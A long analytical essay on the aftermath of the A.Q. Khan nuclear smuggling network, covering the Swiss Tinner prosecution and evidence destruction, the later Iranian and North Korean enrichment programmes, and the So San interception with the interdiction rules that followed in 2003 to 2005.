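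In a proposal quoted in the 2012 judgment, the justice ministry warned the ministers that prosecutors would probably have to drop their investigation if the files were destroyed. It argued that foreign policy and the danger of the files outweighed the interest in a proper trial, and said that the United States was pressing for either the data or its complete destruction. Under IAEA supervision, the police then destroyed about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. Switzerland's president, Pascal Couchepin, announced the destruction on 23 May 2008, two weeks before the police disposed of the last papers.

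Couchepin said the government had wanted to keep weapon designs from terrorists. A diplomat told Crail that a country able to protect billions in numbered bank accounts "can guard a few CDs", and suspected that the real aim was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. Parliament's oversight body, the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, investigated the decision and concluded in *Affaire Tinner* (2009) that it was disproportionate. The delegation's head, Claude Janiak, said without elaborating that the government had acted under pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*.

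The designs were dangerous, and Switzerland, as a state without nuclear weapons, had good reason not to keep them. But the order to destroy the files also covered ordinary evidence. Marco later said the family's accounts had disappeared in the destruction. It is hard to explain on security grounds why the government destroyed financial records, so the diplomat was probably at least partly right.

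The case continued despite the destruction. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor found a copy of the federal police's 2006 report in an archive, with 39 folders of attachments. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion heard of the discovery only after publishing its findings, and had to reopen its inquiry. Swissinfo reported that the government also ordered the quick destruction of the sensitive papers among these copies, but faced demands to keep them until a court had ruled. Other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA also had copies of some evidence. The prosecutors rebuilt much of their case from this material, but did not recover the records of the family's work for the CIA.

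### The plea bargain of 2012

In November 2011 the prosecutors agreed to the Tinners' request for a shortened procedure. In this procedure, defendants accept a charge and sentence negotiated with the prosecutors, and the judges either approve the agreement or send the case to an ordinary trial. The charge against the Tinners covered their conduct only up to 18 June 2003, the date of their contract with the CIA. The prosecutors could not examine the destroyed records and gave the family the benefit of the doubt about anything it had done after that date.

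Under the agreement, Urs and Marco would serve no more time than they had already spent in custody, and Friedrich would receive a suspended sentence and a fine of 70,200 francs. The judges disliked it. For the admitted crimes alone, they would have given each son five years, and Friedrich considerably more because he had brought his sons into the business. They approved it anyway because they thought an ordinary trial could easily end in acquittal, and because part of the case was about to become too old to prosecute.

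The judges also refused to give the Tinners lighter sentences for helping the CIA. Swiss law reduces an offender's sentence for active repentance only if he acts voluntarily and unselfishly. The Tinners had taken money, and secretly working for a foreign intelligence service was itself a crime. The judges asked why they had not gone to the Swiss authorities years earlier, and found their answers unconvincing.

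The family's money was equally hard to explain. At least part of Tahir's 22.5 million francs had gone to suppliers. Nobody could say what had happened to 1.4 million francs sent to a lawyer's account in Massachusetts. Judge Peter Popp told Marco that he was asking only "roughly what you made with this money", and Marco did not reply. The court confiscated only about 170,000 francs of CIA money and about 14,500 francs of suspected earnings from the network, which came from Urs's bank account and the sale of his car. The judges waived any further claim because the records were gone and they expected no help from the United States.

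One more prosecution of the network followed this one, which Albright and Rietz had thought was the last. In November 2014 a Swiss engineer stood trial for designing control electronics for a set of 64 centrifuges. According to the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014), Marco had told the engineer on 18 June 2003 that he was now working for the Americans. The prosecutors had charged the engineer only with work done after that date. The judge reasoned that the Tinners had by then stopped promoting Libya's programme, so the engineer could not have helped them to promote it. He acquitted the engineer and awarded him 35,000 francs.

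### Why so few went to prison

Every defendant could say he did not know what the goods were for, and what he knew was legally decisive. In Switzerland, an exporter who suspects that an unlisted item may go into a nuclear weapon but fails to report it commits a minor offence, while one who knows of that use faces up to ten years in prison. Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, describes the middlemen as clever men who exploited such legal gaps out of greed.

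It was hard to prove what even the Tinners knew. The minutes of a meeting with Khan in October 1998 mentioned equipment to make parts for 2,000 "machines" a year. Friedrich conceded that this probably meant centrifuges but said the family had not assumed so at the time. He also said he had thought the machines were for Pakistan. The judges inferred intent from the family's knowledge of Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998. Without a guilty plea, prosecutors would have had to defend that inference at a full trial.

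The United States often held the best proof of a shipment's purpose. It took the equipment from Tradefin and then refused to give evidence about its nuclear nature unless South Africa held the trial in secret. William Tobey, then a senior official at the Department of Energy, set out the condition in an affidavit in May 2007. South Africa agreed, but the Mail & Guardian and free-speech groups persuaded the court to open the trial. Wisser and Geiges made their plea agreements soon afterwards. David Albright told American RadioWorks that the loss of American evidence may explain why they avoided prison. The timing supports this explanation, although Tobey would not discuss it.

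Albright also complained that American officials had shown Libya's centrifuges to journalists but refused to show them to Swiss prosecutors. Yet German investigators received parts that had gone from Libya to the United States, and the expert from Urenco examined them. The Americans may have treated the two cases differently because a trial of the Tinners threatened to expose CIA operations, while there is no evidence that Lerch's did. In South Africa, the Americans more likely wanted to keep the technology itself secret.

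Intelligence services had put their own work ahead of prosecution before. After a Dutch appeal court overturned Khan's conviction in 1985, the Netherlands did not try him again. Chellaney (2021), in *Why the U.S. let Pakistan nuclear scientist AQ Khan off the hook*, writes that an Amsterdam court lost Khan's files and that the main judge suspected the CIA. The judge's suspicion is not proof, but it is consistent with Lubbers's account that the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan.

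A court needs a witness who can explain in public what he did and when, but the CIA needed the Tinners to keep quiet about its methods. It also needed future informants to believe that it would protect them. Albright and Rietz argue that the US government should have told the family to plead guilty early and ask the Swiss for leniency. The network had collapsed by the time Urs was arrested, so the CIA would have lost little intelligence about Khan from an early plea. But a plea could still have exposed the search of Marco's flat and the sabotage of equipment, which is probably why the Americans resisted.

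### Whether the trials deter anyone

Albright and Rietz say the Tinners' convictions send "a strong message of deterrence". The judges expected less. They accepted sentences they considered too low because an acquittal would have done nothing to prevent such trade. That reasoning supports having some conviction but gives little indication of how much this one would deter.

These outcomes seem unlikely to deter a trafficker. The table lists seven convictions, while the network had an estimated 50 or more key people, and most of the convictions came years after the crimes. TIME's *Nuclear Proliferation* noted before the Tinners' trial that nobody from the network was still in prison. Corera pointed out that a year or two in prison is a weak threat when a contract may be worth millions. Mild penalties had already failed to stop Wisser. After his company sent nuclear-related goods to South Africa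 in the 1980s, German authorities withdrew its export rights, but he still accepted Tahir's offer.

The trials may deter ordinary companies more than people like Wisser. A manufacturer with a legitimate business has more to lose from an investigation, even one that ends in acquittal. Wisser's reaction to the police in 2004 shows that the risk of discovery could frighten even an experienced supplier, but he tried to destroy the evidence instead of reporting what he knew. Nobody has measured how many suppliers turned down similar work after seeing these cases.

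The Tinner case may also have discouraged informants. Urs and Marco spent longer in prison than Lerch, who is not known to have helped any intelligence service. Much of that time was pretrial detention, which the courts ordered partly because they feared the brothers would flee abroad. A supplier deciding whether to approach the CIA would have good reason to ask whether it could protect him from prosecution in his own country.

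## What the break-up left behind: copied designs and later supply networks

Prosecutors could imprison some of Khan's associates for a time, and the United States could take away Libya's centrifuge parts, but neither measure removed the designs from circulation. Khan had started in 1975 with copied blueprints, and by 2003 members of his network had been copying and selling designs for more than fifteen years, eventually as computer files.

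### Designs on many computers

While checking Libya's account, the IAEA noticed that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. In September 2008 it told its board that this was a serious concern, especially because some of the information dealt with weapon design. Inspectors had learned that network members had access to substantial information on making a nuclear weapon. Some members held papers more up to date than a related document in Iran.

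The centrifuge files probably mattered more to the trade. Albright and Hinderstein call the network's "virtual library" of designs and detailed manufacturing manuals the key to its success. With those manuals, machinists in an ordinary shop could make parts for a centrifuge they had never seen. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2006 that the same files could form the core of a new network.

The weapon designs caused more alarm. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners. According to Albright, the files included weapon designs that were smaller and more sophisticated than the one Libya had bought. They would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were both struggling to make a warhead that would fit on their missiles. The Swiss government had no weapons experts and asked the IAEA for help in 2006. The agency advised it to contact the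 United States or the five recognised nuclear powers as a group.

Albright reports that Pakistani officials were shocked when a senior IAEA official told them about the files, because they realised that the designs must have come from their own arsenal. Crail reports that Pakistan's foreign ministry publicly denied in June 2008 that any foreigner had access to the country's nuclear designs. The officials' private reaction is more convincing than the denial, but Albright is the only source for it.

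It is unclear why the Tinners had the designs. Albright thinks they must have sold the designs for Khan or intended to, since a weapon design was a good way to get customers to buy the much more expensive centrifuges. The family might also have kept the files to bargain with if they were arrested. The Tinners had not told the CIA about the files, and they refused to help the Swiss authorities find other copies.

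Other copies of the design probably existed. Crail wrote that it had reportedly turned up on network-linked computers in Bangkok and several other cities. If so, Switzerland eliminated only one set when it destroyed the Tinners' files. A senior IAEA official asked Albright how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who had them. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, warned that other countries or even al-Qaeda could have received a weapon design, according to Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* Khan is known to have visited Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, which added to such suspicions. But nobody has shown that the advanced design reached Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group.

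A weapon design is also of little use without enriched uranium or plutonium and the practical skill to work with them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI systems may reduce the skill needed by guiding less experienced staff through the work. They also cite a more optimistic scholar, who expects states to have trouble absorbing such tools, as they did with earlier technologies. Libya's unopened crates fit the optimistic view. But if AI does reduce the skill needed, the copied files will become more useful over time, because a buyer will need fewer experts to make sense of them.

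### The fourth customer

Some of the network's equipment is also missing. *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (Pollack, 2012) reports that the IAEA eventually traced almost all the centrifuge components and materials from Tahir's operation, but investigators found records of shipments that matched nothing in Libya, Dubai, Malaysia or anywhere between. Olli Heinonen, who led the agency's investigation, told Pollack that the goods might have been destroyed, dumped or stored somewhere. He also said that network members used "the fourth customer" as a code, and that the IAEA never learned whom they meant.

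Some equipment from Libya's first order had ended up in Iran, so a later consignment could also have gone to another buyer. A more ordinary possibility is that some suppliers destroyed what they had, as Gerhard Wisser proposed to do with the pipework for Libya's plant. The network also routinely falsified invoices, so some of the unmatched records may describe shipments that never took place.

Investigators looked mainly in the Middle East, because Khan had travelled there. Their strongest lead was a large building at Hasakah in north-eastern Syria, whose outline in satellite photographs resembled the plans for Libya's enrichment plant, but it turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

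Pollack proposed a much less likely candidate, India, the country against which Khan had built Pakistan's bomb. He pointed out that Iran, North Korea and India were the only other countries known to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's, and that Iran and North Korea had bought theirs from Khan. India's government had advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts with specifications that closely resembled the Urenco design behind Pakistan's L-2. A South African court document also showed that Wisser had supplied India's centrifuge programme from the late 1980s.

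Musharraf wrote in his 2006 memoir that there was "a strong probability" that India's programme had roots in the Dubai network. He blamed Indians employed there, though Pollack found no sign that the Dubai firm regularly employed any. Khan first suggested to his interrogators that his foreign suppliers had served both Pakistan and India without telling either, and later that an Indian connection inside the Dubai operation had exploited him. Pollack treats this change as a sign of guilt. He added, at an event summarised in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The A.Q. Khan Network and its Fourth Customer* (2012), that the enmity between the two countries would explain why Khan never admitted to a fourth customer.

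Jeffrey Lewis supported him in *India Was Khan's Fourth Customer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Lewis considers it beyond dispute that India was a customer of the network, because South African members had sold India flow meters that could withstand UF6. He also noted that Khan's pardon would lapse if evidence emerged of nuclear exports to any country other than Iran, North Korea or Libya. That gave Khan a strong reason to hide another customer, but he would have had the same reason whichever country it was.

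Sinha's *Playboy Magazine And AQ Khan* treated the theory as the latest fiction in the story. Pollack himself cautioned on Arms Control Wonk (2012) that India's programme had begun with its own work and did not necessarily copy any foreign machine exactly. It seems only to have absorbed some foreign designs and equipment.

The evidence shows that India bought from Wisser, but not that it bought from Khan. Wisser ran his own firm and could have sold flow meters to anyone. His sales to India also began in the late 1980s, before the network had concluded its first deal with Libya, so it would be odd to call India the "fourth" customer unless the numbering ignored the order of sales. The missing shipments came from Tahir's operation, which developed around the Libyan order a decade later, when India was buying parts almost openly. India may have bought from some of Khan's suppliers while the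 fourth customer, if there was one, was someone else.

### What Iran built

According to Albright and Hinderstein, Iran bought the L-1 designs in 1987 and had the L-2 drawings by 1995 or 1996. Iran told the IAEA that it did no work on the L-2 until 2002, but the agency questioned this. Iran took about sixteen years to get from its first purchase to the plant that inspectors saw at Natanz in 2003.

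How much of this progress Iran owed to Khan is disputed. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge expert then at Princeton, told Pollack that Khan was "consciously selling junk", including incomplete or rejected drawings and broken parts. Kemp thought that technical experts in the customer countries soon realised they would have to reinvent the centrifuge themselves. Albright and Hinderstein think that the network let Iran skip many difficult stages of research. Iran's slow progress supports Kemp's opinion of the goods, but the machines at Natanz were still recognisably based on Urenco's designs, because Iranian engineers had learned which design to pursue even from poor drawings.

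Iran went on to develop its own centrifuges. Daniel Salisbury, writing for RUSI in 2023, counted at least ten models in four generations. By February 2025, Iran had nearly 13,355 advanced centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* lists about 6,200 IR-1s, Iran's version of the L-1, though most of that total is based on the number Iran had planned to install. On these figures, nearly a third of Iran's centrifuges were still IR-1s, the type whose plans it had bought in a Dubai hotel room.

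In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The institute concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Shortly before the attacks, The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reported that the IAEA did not know how many more centrifuges Iran had made in recent years and kept elsewhere.

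Inspectors have learned little since. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA arranged to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, so they could not verify its stock of highly enriched uranium either. An IAEA report (2026) also refers to the need for inventories of Iran's centrifuges and related equipment.

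The kind of supplier records that helped inspectors in Libya would reveal much less about Iran, which now makes its own centrifuges.

### What North Korea built

Khan is known to have delivered around two dozen centrifuges to North Korea, a tiny number compared with Libya's order. He reportedly told a Pakistani general that he had also supplied North Korea in the 1980s, but that it could not use what it had bought. In 2010, North Korea showed American visitors about 2,000 centrifuges that resembled Pakistan's L-2. It must have made or bought nearly all of them without Khan.

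The programme has grown quickly since. In August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment building, with room for up to 28 cascades, at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex (Reuters, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it identified the building by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images taken during construction. The agency also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had begun operating in January.

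By late October the original Yongbyon plant had another extension, at least on the outside, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear watchdog* (2026). South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment sites every day.

The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites a March 2026 estimate that North Korea has about 60 warheads. Khan is not responsible for all of them, because the country also makes plutonium and had a plutonium-based weapons programme before his main deliveries. He used that fact to excuse himself, telling his interrogators that North Korea did not need his technology for military purposes. The excuse is weak because enrichment gave North Korea another route to weapons material, and it has spent heavily on expanding that route.

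### States that buy for themselves

Salisbury found that no network quite like Khan's had appeared in the twenty years after the seizure at Taranto. Iran and North Korea instead relied heavily on their own illicit buying abroad, using the methods Khan had developed for Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s, before he began to export.

In such an arrangement, the customer directs the work. An existing government programme decides what it lacks, and its agents look for a company that will sell the part, often under a false description. No one offers the government a complete plant, and the supplier may know nothing about centrifuges. Libya depended on Khan's associates to choose the design, divide up the manufacturing and train its technicians, whereas Iran and North Korea can do this work themselves.

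Outside suppliers have also become easier to find. Salisbury notes that more information about the technology is now public and that more companies can make the high-quality dual-use goods it requires. A state with competent engineers therefore has less need for a middleman like Khan, who charged high prices and sometimes had to replace defective goods.

Pakistan's own nuclear purchasing did not depend on Khan's exports. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006, two years after Khan's confession, that Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme still needed foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments. *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*, by Kerr, described the country as both a customer and a supplier in the clandestine trade. Khan's removal ended a large export business, but Pakistan still needed the kinds of goods that his suppliers had first come together to provide.

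State buying spreads the technology less than Khan's sales did, because it does not give new countries a programme, but it is harder to end. When the authorities arrested Khan's organisers and exposed his workshops, Libya had nobody else who could finish the plant. But a government that loses a purchasing agent or a shipment can hire another agent and order again. The CIA's method of posing as a supplier should still work against these governments, since they have to deal with companies they do not control, but it can only delay a programme that has its own designs and engineers.

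North Korea might also become a seller. It exported a nuclear reactor to Syria, and Israel bombed the unfinished reactor in 2007. Salisbury adds that North Korea supplied nuclear material to Libya through Khan's network, but this is less certain. The IAEA analysed the impurities in Libya's UF6 and found no match in its historical databases, while Tahir said the material had come from Pakistan.

Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2006 that North Korea could replace Pakistan as a major supplier, and that Iran could also begin to sell. Salisbury considers the North Korean danger real because the country needs money and already has people buying for it abroad who could learn to sell. He expects that its leaders would have to approve any such trade, which would leave less room for a man like Khan to act on his own. Their approval would also make the trade harder to stop, because nobody could persuade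 North Korea to put its own leaders under house arrest, as the United States persuaded Pakistan to do with Khan.

### Whether the break-up came too late

The case for the break-up is that it stopped Khan, the only supplier who could offer a state's designs together with private manufacturers. Libya, the customer that needed this combination most, lost its chance of an enrichment plant when the network collapsed. More than twenty years later, no other private seller of a complete programme has come to light.

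That record is encouraging but not conclusive. Khan had been selling for about sixteen years before his network became public, and Western agencies were watching him for most of that time. A successor that began in the 2010s might still be unknown.

The opposing view is that the network's most capable customers had already bought what they needed, drawings in Iran's case and centrifuges in North Korea's. By October 2003, Libya was the only known customer still waiting for a large order, and it was the least able to use what it had ordered.

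The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* gives evidence that governments could have acted earlier. It reports that at least 18 months before Khan sold the weapon plans, American and British intelligence had concluded that he was running an international smuggling ring, with Libya as a suspected customer. Libya received the plans in late 2001 or early 2002, so the agencies had probably reached this conclusion by about mid-2000. This does not settle when Urs Tinner began informing, but it means ignorance of Libya's interest cannot explain why the agencies waited the next three years.

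Closing the network in 2000 would probably have kept the weapon documents and most of the L-2 parts out of Libya, and might have prevented the delivery to North Korea. It would have made almost no difference to Iran, which already had the drawings. Governments would have had to act by the mid-1990s to stop Iran.

The break-up therefore came too late to keep centrifuge technology from Iran and North Korea, but in time to stop Libya and any customers who might have followed. The value of stopping later customers depends on how many there would have been, and Khan did not find buyers easily. Iraq suspected a trap, and South Africa, which his German associates approached in the late 1980s, already had a centrifuge programme. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said he had rejected a written offer from Khan in 2001.

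These failures are less reassuring than they look. Libya also turned Khan down at first but eventually placed the largest order he ever received. Syria, which by Assad's account refused Khan's offer, was building a reactor with North Korean help by 2007.

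## The So San affair and the rules made in 2003 and 2004

Governments broke up the Khan network mainly by spying on it, but spying on one network does not give them general power over other networks' cargo. The rules meant to supply that power date from 2003 and 2004 and grew out of a failure that did not involve Khan. In December 2002, ten months before the seizure at Taranto, Spanish commandos found North Korean Scud missiles aboard the freighter So San. The United States then let the ship deliver them to Yemen.

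### Missiles under the cement

American intelligence had followed the So San from North Korea since mid-November and suspected that it was heading for Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Releases Ship With Scuds* (2002). At Washington's request, Spanish warships intercepted it about 600 miles off Yemen. The ship flew no flag, and someone had painted over its name. It kept trying to get away after a frigate fired three warning shots, so Spanish marksmen shot at cables on the ship to clear the way for commandos, who came down ropes from a helicopter. The commandos found 15 complete Scuds, 15 warheads and missile fuel under sacks of cement. Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles* dates the boarding to 9 December, citing Spain's defence minister, though some accounts give the 10th.

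The American government at first treated the boarding as a triumph. On 11 December Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told reporters in Djibouti that the missiles were "not going to get there", wherever they were headed. A few hours later, in Qatar, he said he would leave the matter to Washington. Yemen had meanwhile claimed the cargo in a letter of protest. It said it had bought the missiles for its own defence under an old contract, and promised not to pass them on. After telephone calls with Vice President Cheney and Colin Powell, the United States released the ship, and the missiles reached Yemen on 14 December. North Korea called the boarding "unpardonable piracy".

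In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), the president's spokesman explained the decision by saying that the United States had authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize the shipment". Washington also had a political reason, because Yemen was helping it against al-Qaeda. Yemen had already promised in 2001 and August 2002 to stop buying North Korean missiles. A senior Pentagon official said "We need them" when the Los Angeles Times asked why Washington would accept the promise once more.

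Fleischer also said that missiles on their way to a hostile regime "would have been a different matter". For Iraq, the difference would have been legal as well as political, because the Security Council had banned arms sales to Iraq in 1990. No such ban covered Yemen or North Korea's missile exports.

### Why Spain could search the ship but not keep the cargo

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state authority over its ships on the high seas, with a few exceptions. The law professor Kirgis explained in *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas* (2002) that the So San fell under an exception for ships without nationality, which covers a ship that flies no flag and has no other clear link to a registry. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) calls the ship North Korean-flagged, but also explains that the boarding was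 legal because North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name.

The exception allows a boarding party to check the ship's papers and to look further if suspicion remains. Kirgis reads the convention as requiring suspicion of one of the offences it lists, such as piracy, and carrying weapons is not among them. A merchant ship that carries missiles breaks international law only if the voyage violates a treaty obligation of the state responsible for it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, the main arrangement on missile exports, is voluntary, and neither North Korea nor Yemen belonged to it.

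Kirgis considered two other grounds for keeping the missiles and found both weak. The old law of contraband lets a country at war confiscate military goods on their way to its enemy, but no country was at war with Yemen. The right of self-defence requires an actual or imminent attack, and a shipment of missiles does not by itself amount to either.

The So San's manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement and apparently nothing else. Italian customs could hold undeclared cargo at Taranto, but no country's customs law applied in the Arabian Sea. Fleischer conceded that hiding the missiles did not break any rules. The two cases ended differently largely because of where the ships were when officials opened the cargo.

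### From Krakow to Paris

Bush announced the PSI at Wawel Castle in Krakow on 31 May 2003, in a few sentences of a speech mostly about NATO and terrorism (White House, *Remarks by the President to the People of Poland*, 2003). When weapons of mass destruction are in transit, he said, "we must have the means and authority to seize them." The United States and several allies had begun working on agreements to search suspect ships and planes.

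The So San was only part of the reason for this. The administration's national strategy against weapons of mass destruction, published in the same week as the boarding, already made interdiction a priority. Officials must have drafted it before they knew they would have to give the missiles back. The affair showed them that a navy could find the right ship and board it without casualties, yet still fail to stop the delivery.

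Fleischer had instead suggested a "second look" at the weak international rules on missile exports. A binding ban would have prohibited such exports directly, but only for states that accepted it, and North Korea was unlikely to. The PSI concentrated on how the goods travel and did not address what states may sell.

Ten countries worked with the United States on the details: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. In September 2003 the eleven governments issued the Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris. Participants commit themselves to interdicting weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials, to exchanging information quickly, and to strengthening their own laws. They also commit themselves to six kinds of action:

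- They will not carry such cargo, or let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it.
- They will board and search suspect ships flying their own flag, either on their own initiative or when another state shows good cause.
- They will "seriously consider" letting other states board those ships.
- They will stop and search suspect ships in their own waters, and may make a search the condition for entering port.
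- They will make suspect aircraft land for inspection, or refuse them permission to fly over.
- They will inspect suspect cargo where smugglers use their ports or airfields for transshipment.

The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing the Khan network's methods. But it applies only to cargo that officials already have reason to suspect, and customs officers had no reason to suspect the parts that passed through Dubai.

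All six apply only "to the extent their national legal authorities permit". The statement also lets the participants involved in an operation decide which states or groups are "of proliferation concern", meaning that they are trying to acquire such weapons or are trading in them. *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, a chapter in a book on nuclear non-proliferation law, notes that readers in 2003 took this to mean North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. It describes Khan's network as the model for the private actors. That description is probably influenced by hindsight, because the network's sales to Libya became public only after the Paris meeting.

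Because the definition was flexible, the eleven governments did not have to argue over a list of names. They could also leave out their friends, and states outside the group had no say in who counted as a danger.

### What the PSI lacks

The founders called the PSI "an activity not an organization", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* (2022). The PSI has no treaty, secretariat or budget of its own. Military, police, intelligence and legal officials from 21 countries meet as the Operational Experts Group to plan exercises and discuss problems. A government joins by endorsing the principles and does not have to take part in any operation.

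More than 100 governments have endorsed the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles, which would have been unlikely if the principles had created enforceable duties. The founders agreed on the text just over three months after the Krakow announcement. But the PSI gives nobody the "authority" that Bush said was missing. To seize cargo it could not seize before, a participant has to change its own law, sign an agreement with a flag state, or persuade the Security Council to act.

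### Who may stop a ship, and where

A coastal state's powers shrink as a ship gets further from its ports.

| Where the ship is | Who may stop and search it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| In port or internal waters | The coastal state, under its ordinary law | Officials need a breach of local law to keep the cargo |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | The coastal state, in some cases | Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" |
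| Contiguous zone, up to 24 nautical miles out | The coastal state, for customs and a few similar purposes | The offence must concern its territory or territorial sea |
| Beyond that | The flag state, or another state with its consent | Few exceptions, including ships without nationality |

Ports are by far the easiest place to intercept a shipment. The Congressional Research Service describes the usual approach as the "broken tail-light scenario". A police officer who suspects a driver of something serious may stop the car for a faulty light, and customs officers may likewise hold suspect goods over a false declaration or a missing licence. This works only if the law of the country where the port is located contains a suitable offence, which is why the principles emphasise national legislation so heavily.

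Stopping a ship is harder to justify in the territorial sea. Passage stops being innocent when a ship threatens the coastal state's peace or security, and the Law of the Sea Convention lists activities that have this effect. Carrying weapons parts as cargo is not on the list. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared the list exhaustive. That reading suited their large navies, but it makes it awkward for Washington to argue that cargo alone makes passage non-innocent. A coastal state has a stronger case for stopping a ship bound for one of its ports, because it may set conditions for entry.

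Government ships and aircraft are immune from search and seizure outside their own country unless their government consents. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Pakistani military transport plane that reportedly collected missile parts in North Korea in the summer of 2002. No PSI participant could lawfully have seized its cargo without Pakistan's consent. If Khan bartered centrifuges for missiles, as analysts suspect, the initiative would have given participants no authority to stop flights like this one.

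### Two hours to answer

On the high seas, most operations depend on the consent of the flag state, whose officials may receive the request at night or be slow to answer it. More than 70 per cent of commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's. Many owners choose a "flag of convenience" from a country that offers low taxes and light regulation. The United States therefore asked the large registries to settle consent procedures in advance.

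Liberia signed the first boarding agreement in February 2004 and Panama the second that May. Liberia then had about 1,500 oceangoing ships and Panama nearly 5,000, according to the Arms Control Association. Bush put their combined share of world shipping at roughly 30 per cent (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2004). Nine more countries had signed by 2010, among them the Marshall Islands, Malta, the Bahamas and Mongolia, which is landlocked but runs a shipping registry.

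The U.S. State Department's *Ship Boarding Agreements* explains the procedure, which was modelled on earlier agreements against drug smuggling. If American officials suspect a ship flying Panama's flag, they ask Panama to confirm that the ship is on its register and to authorise a boarding, a search and, if necessary, the detention of the ship and its cargo. The Arms Control Association reports that if Panama does not answer within two hours, the Americans may treat its silence as consent. Panama may make the same request about American ships.

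Panama can still refuse permission to board. The Congressional Research Service also warns that permission to board does not necessarily include permission to seize, so a boarding party could find the cargo and then have to wait for a second decision. Each agreement applies only to the United States and the country that signed it, though Panama and Liberia can sign similar ones with other countries.

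Antigua and Barbuda, whose flag the BBC China flew, signed an agreement in 2010. If it had signed before October 2003, the United States could have asked to board the freighter at sea. Going through the German owner might still have been better, because it brought the containers under Italian customs law.

The American agreements with these registries make sense because so many ships belong to a few of them. A 2012 study by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, is often used to justify the American focus on the registries, but it gives weaker support. It attributed over 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of destabilising arms, dual-use goods and drugs to ships under flags of convenience. A similar proportion of all merchant ships fly a foreign flag, so that share is less striking than it looks.

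### The 2005 protocol

The boarding agreements do not settle whether the shipment is a crime, but a 2005 protocol to the Suppression of Unlawful Acts (SUA) convention partly does. The original convention, a 1988 treaty on the safety of shipping, dealt mainly with hijacking and violence at sea. The protocol requires its members to make it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by ship, along with certain materials and equipment for making or delivering them. It also sets out a boarding procedure, under which the flag state must still consent but may declare in advance that others can board if it has not replied within four hours.

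For dual-use equipment, prosecutors have to show that the carrier intended it for a weapon. Khan's middlemen escaped serious punishment largely because it was hard to prove they knew what the equipment was for, and a shipping company usually knows less about its cargo than they did. The protocol also exempts nuclear trade that is legitimate under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, which has never joined the treaty, objected that the exemption was discriminatory.

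Governments have been slow to join the protocol, which came into force only in July 2010. The United States, which had pressed for it, ratified it in 2015, almost seven years after the Senate gave its consent. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* shows 55 parties by September 2026. Panama and the Marshall Islands are among them, but Liberia, China and North Korea are not. Australia, Britain, Italy, Japan and Poland, five of the eleven governments that wrote the Paris principles, are not parties either.

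### Would the So San's missiles get through today?

If the same ship left North Korea today, carrying the same Scuds under cement to the Yemeni government, Spain could board it on the same ground as in 2002. The ship would have no nationality, so Spain would not need a flag state's consent, and the boarding agreements would not matter.

None of the instruments described so far would have let Spain keep the missiles. The Paris principles commit Spain to seizing such cargo only where the law already permits it, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that the PSI alone would have changed the outcome. The SUA protocol covers missile equipment only if it is meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and Yemen said it wanted the Scuds for ordinary defence.

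The Security Council has since supplied the missing authority, though only for North Korea. After the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, the Council banned it from exporting missiles. Resolution 1874, which followed the second test in 2009, requires states to seize banned goods found in inspections. Two resolutions in 2017 tightened the rules. If Spain stopped the So San under these rules, it would have to seize the Scuds, whatever Yemen said about its contract.

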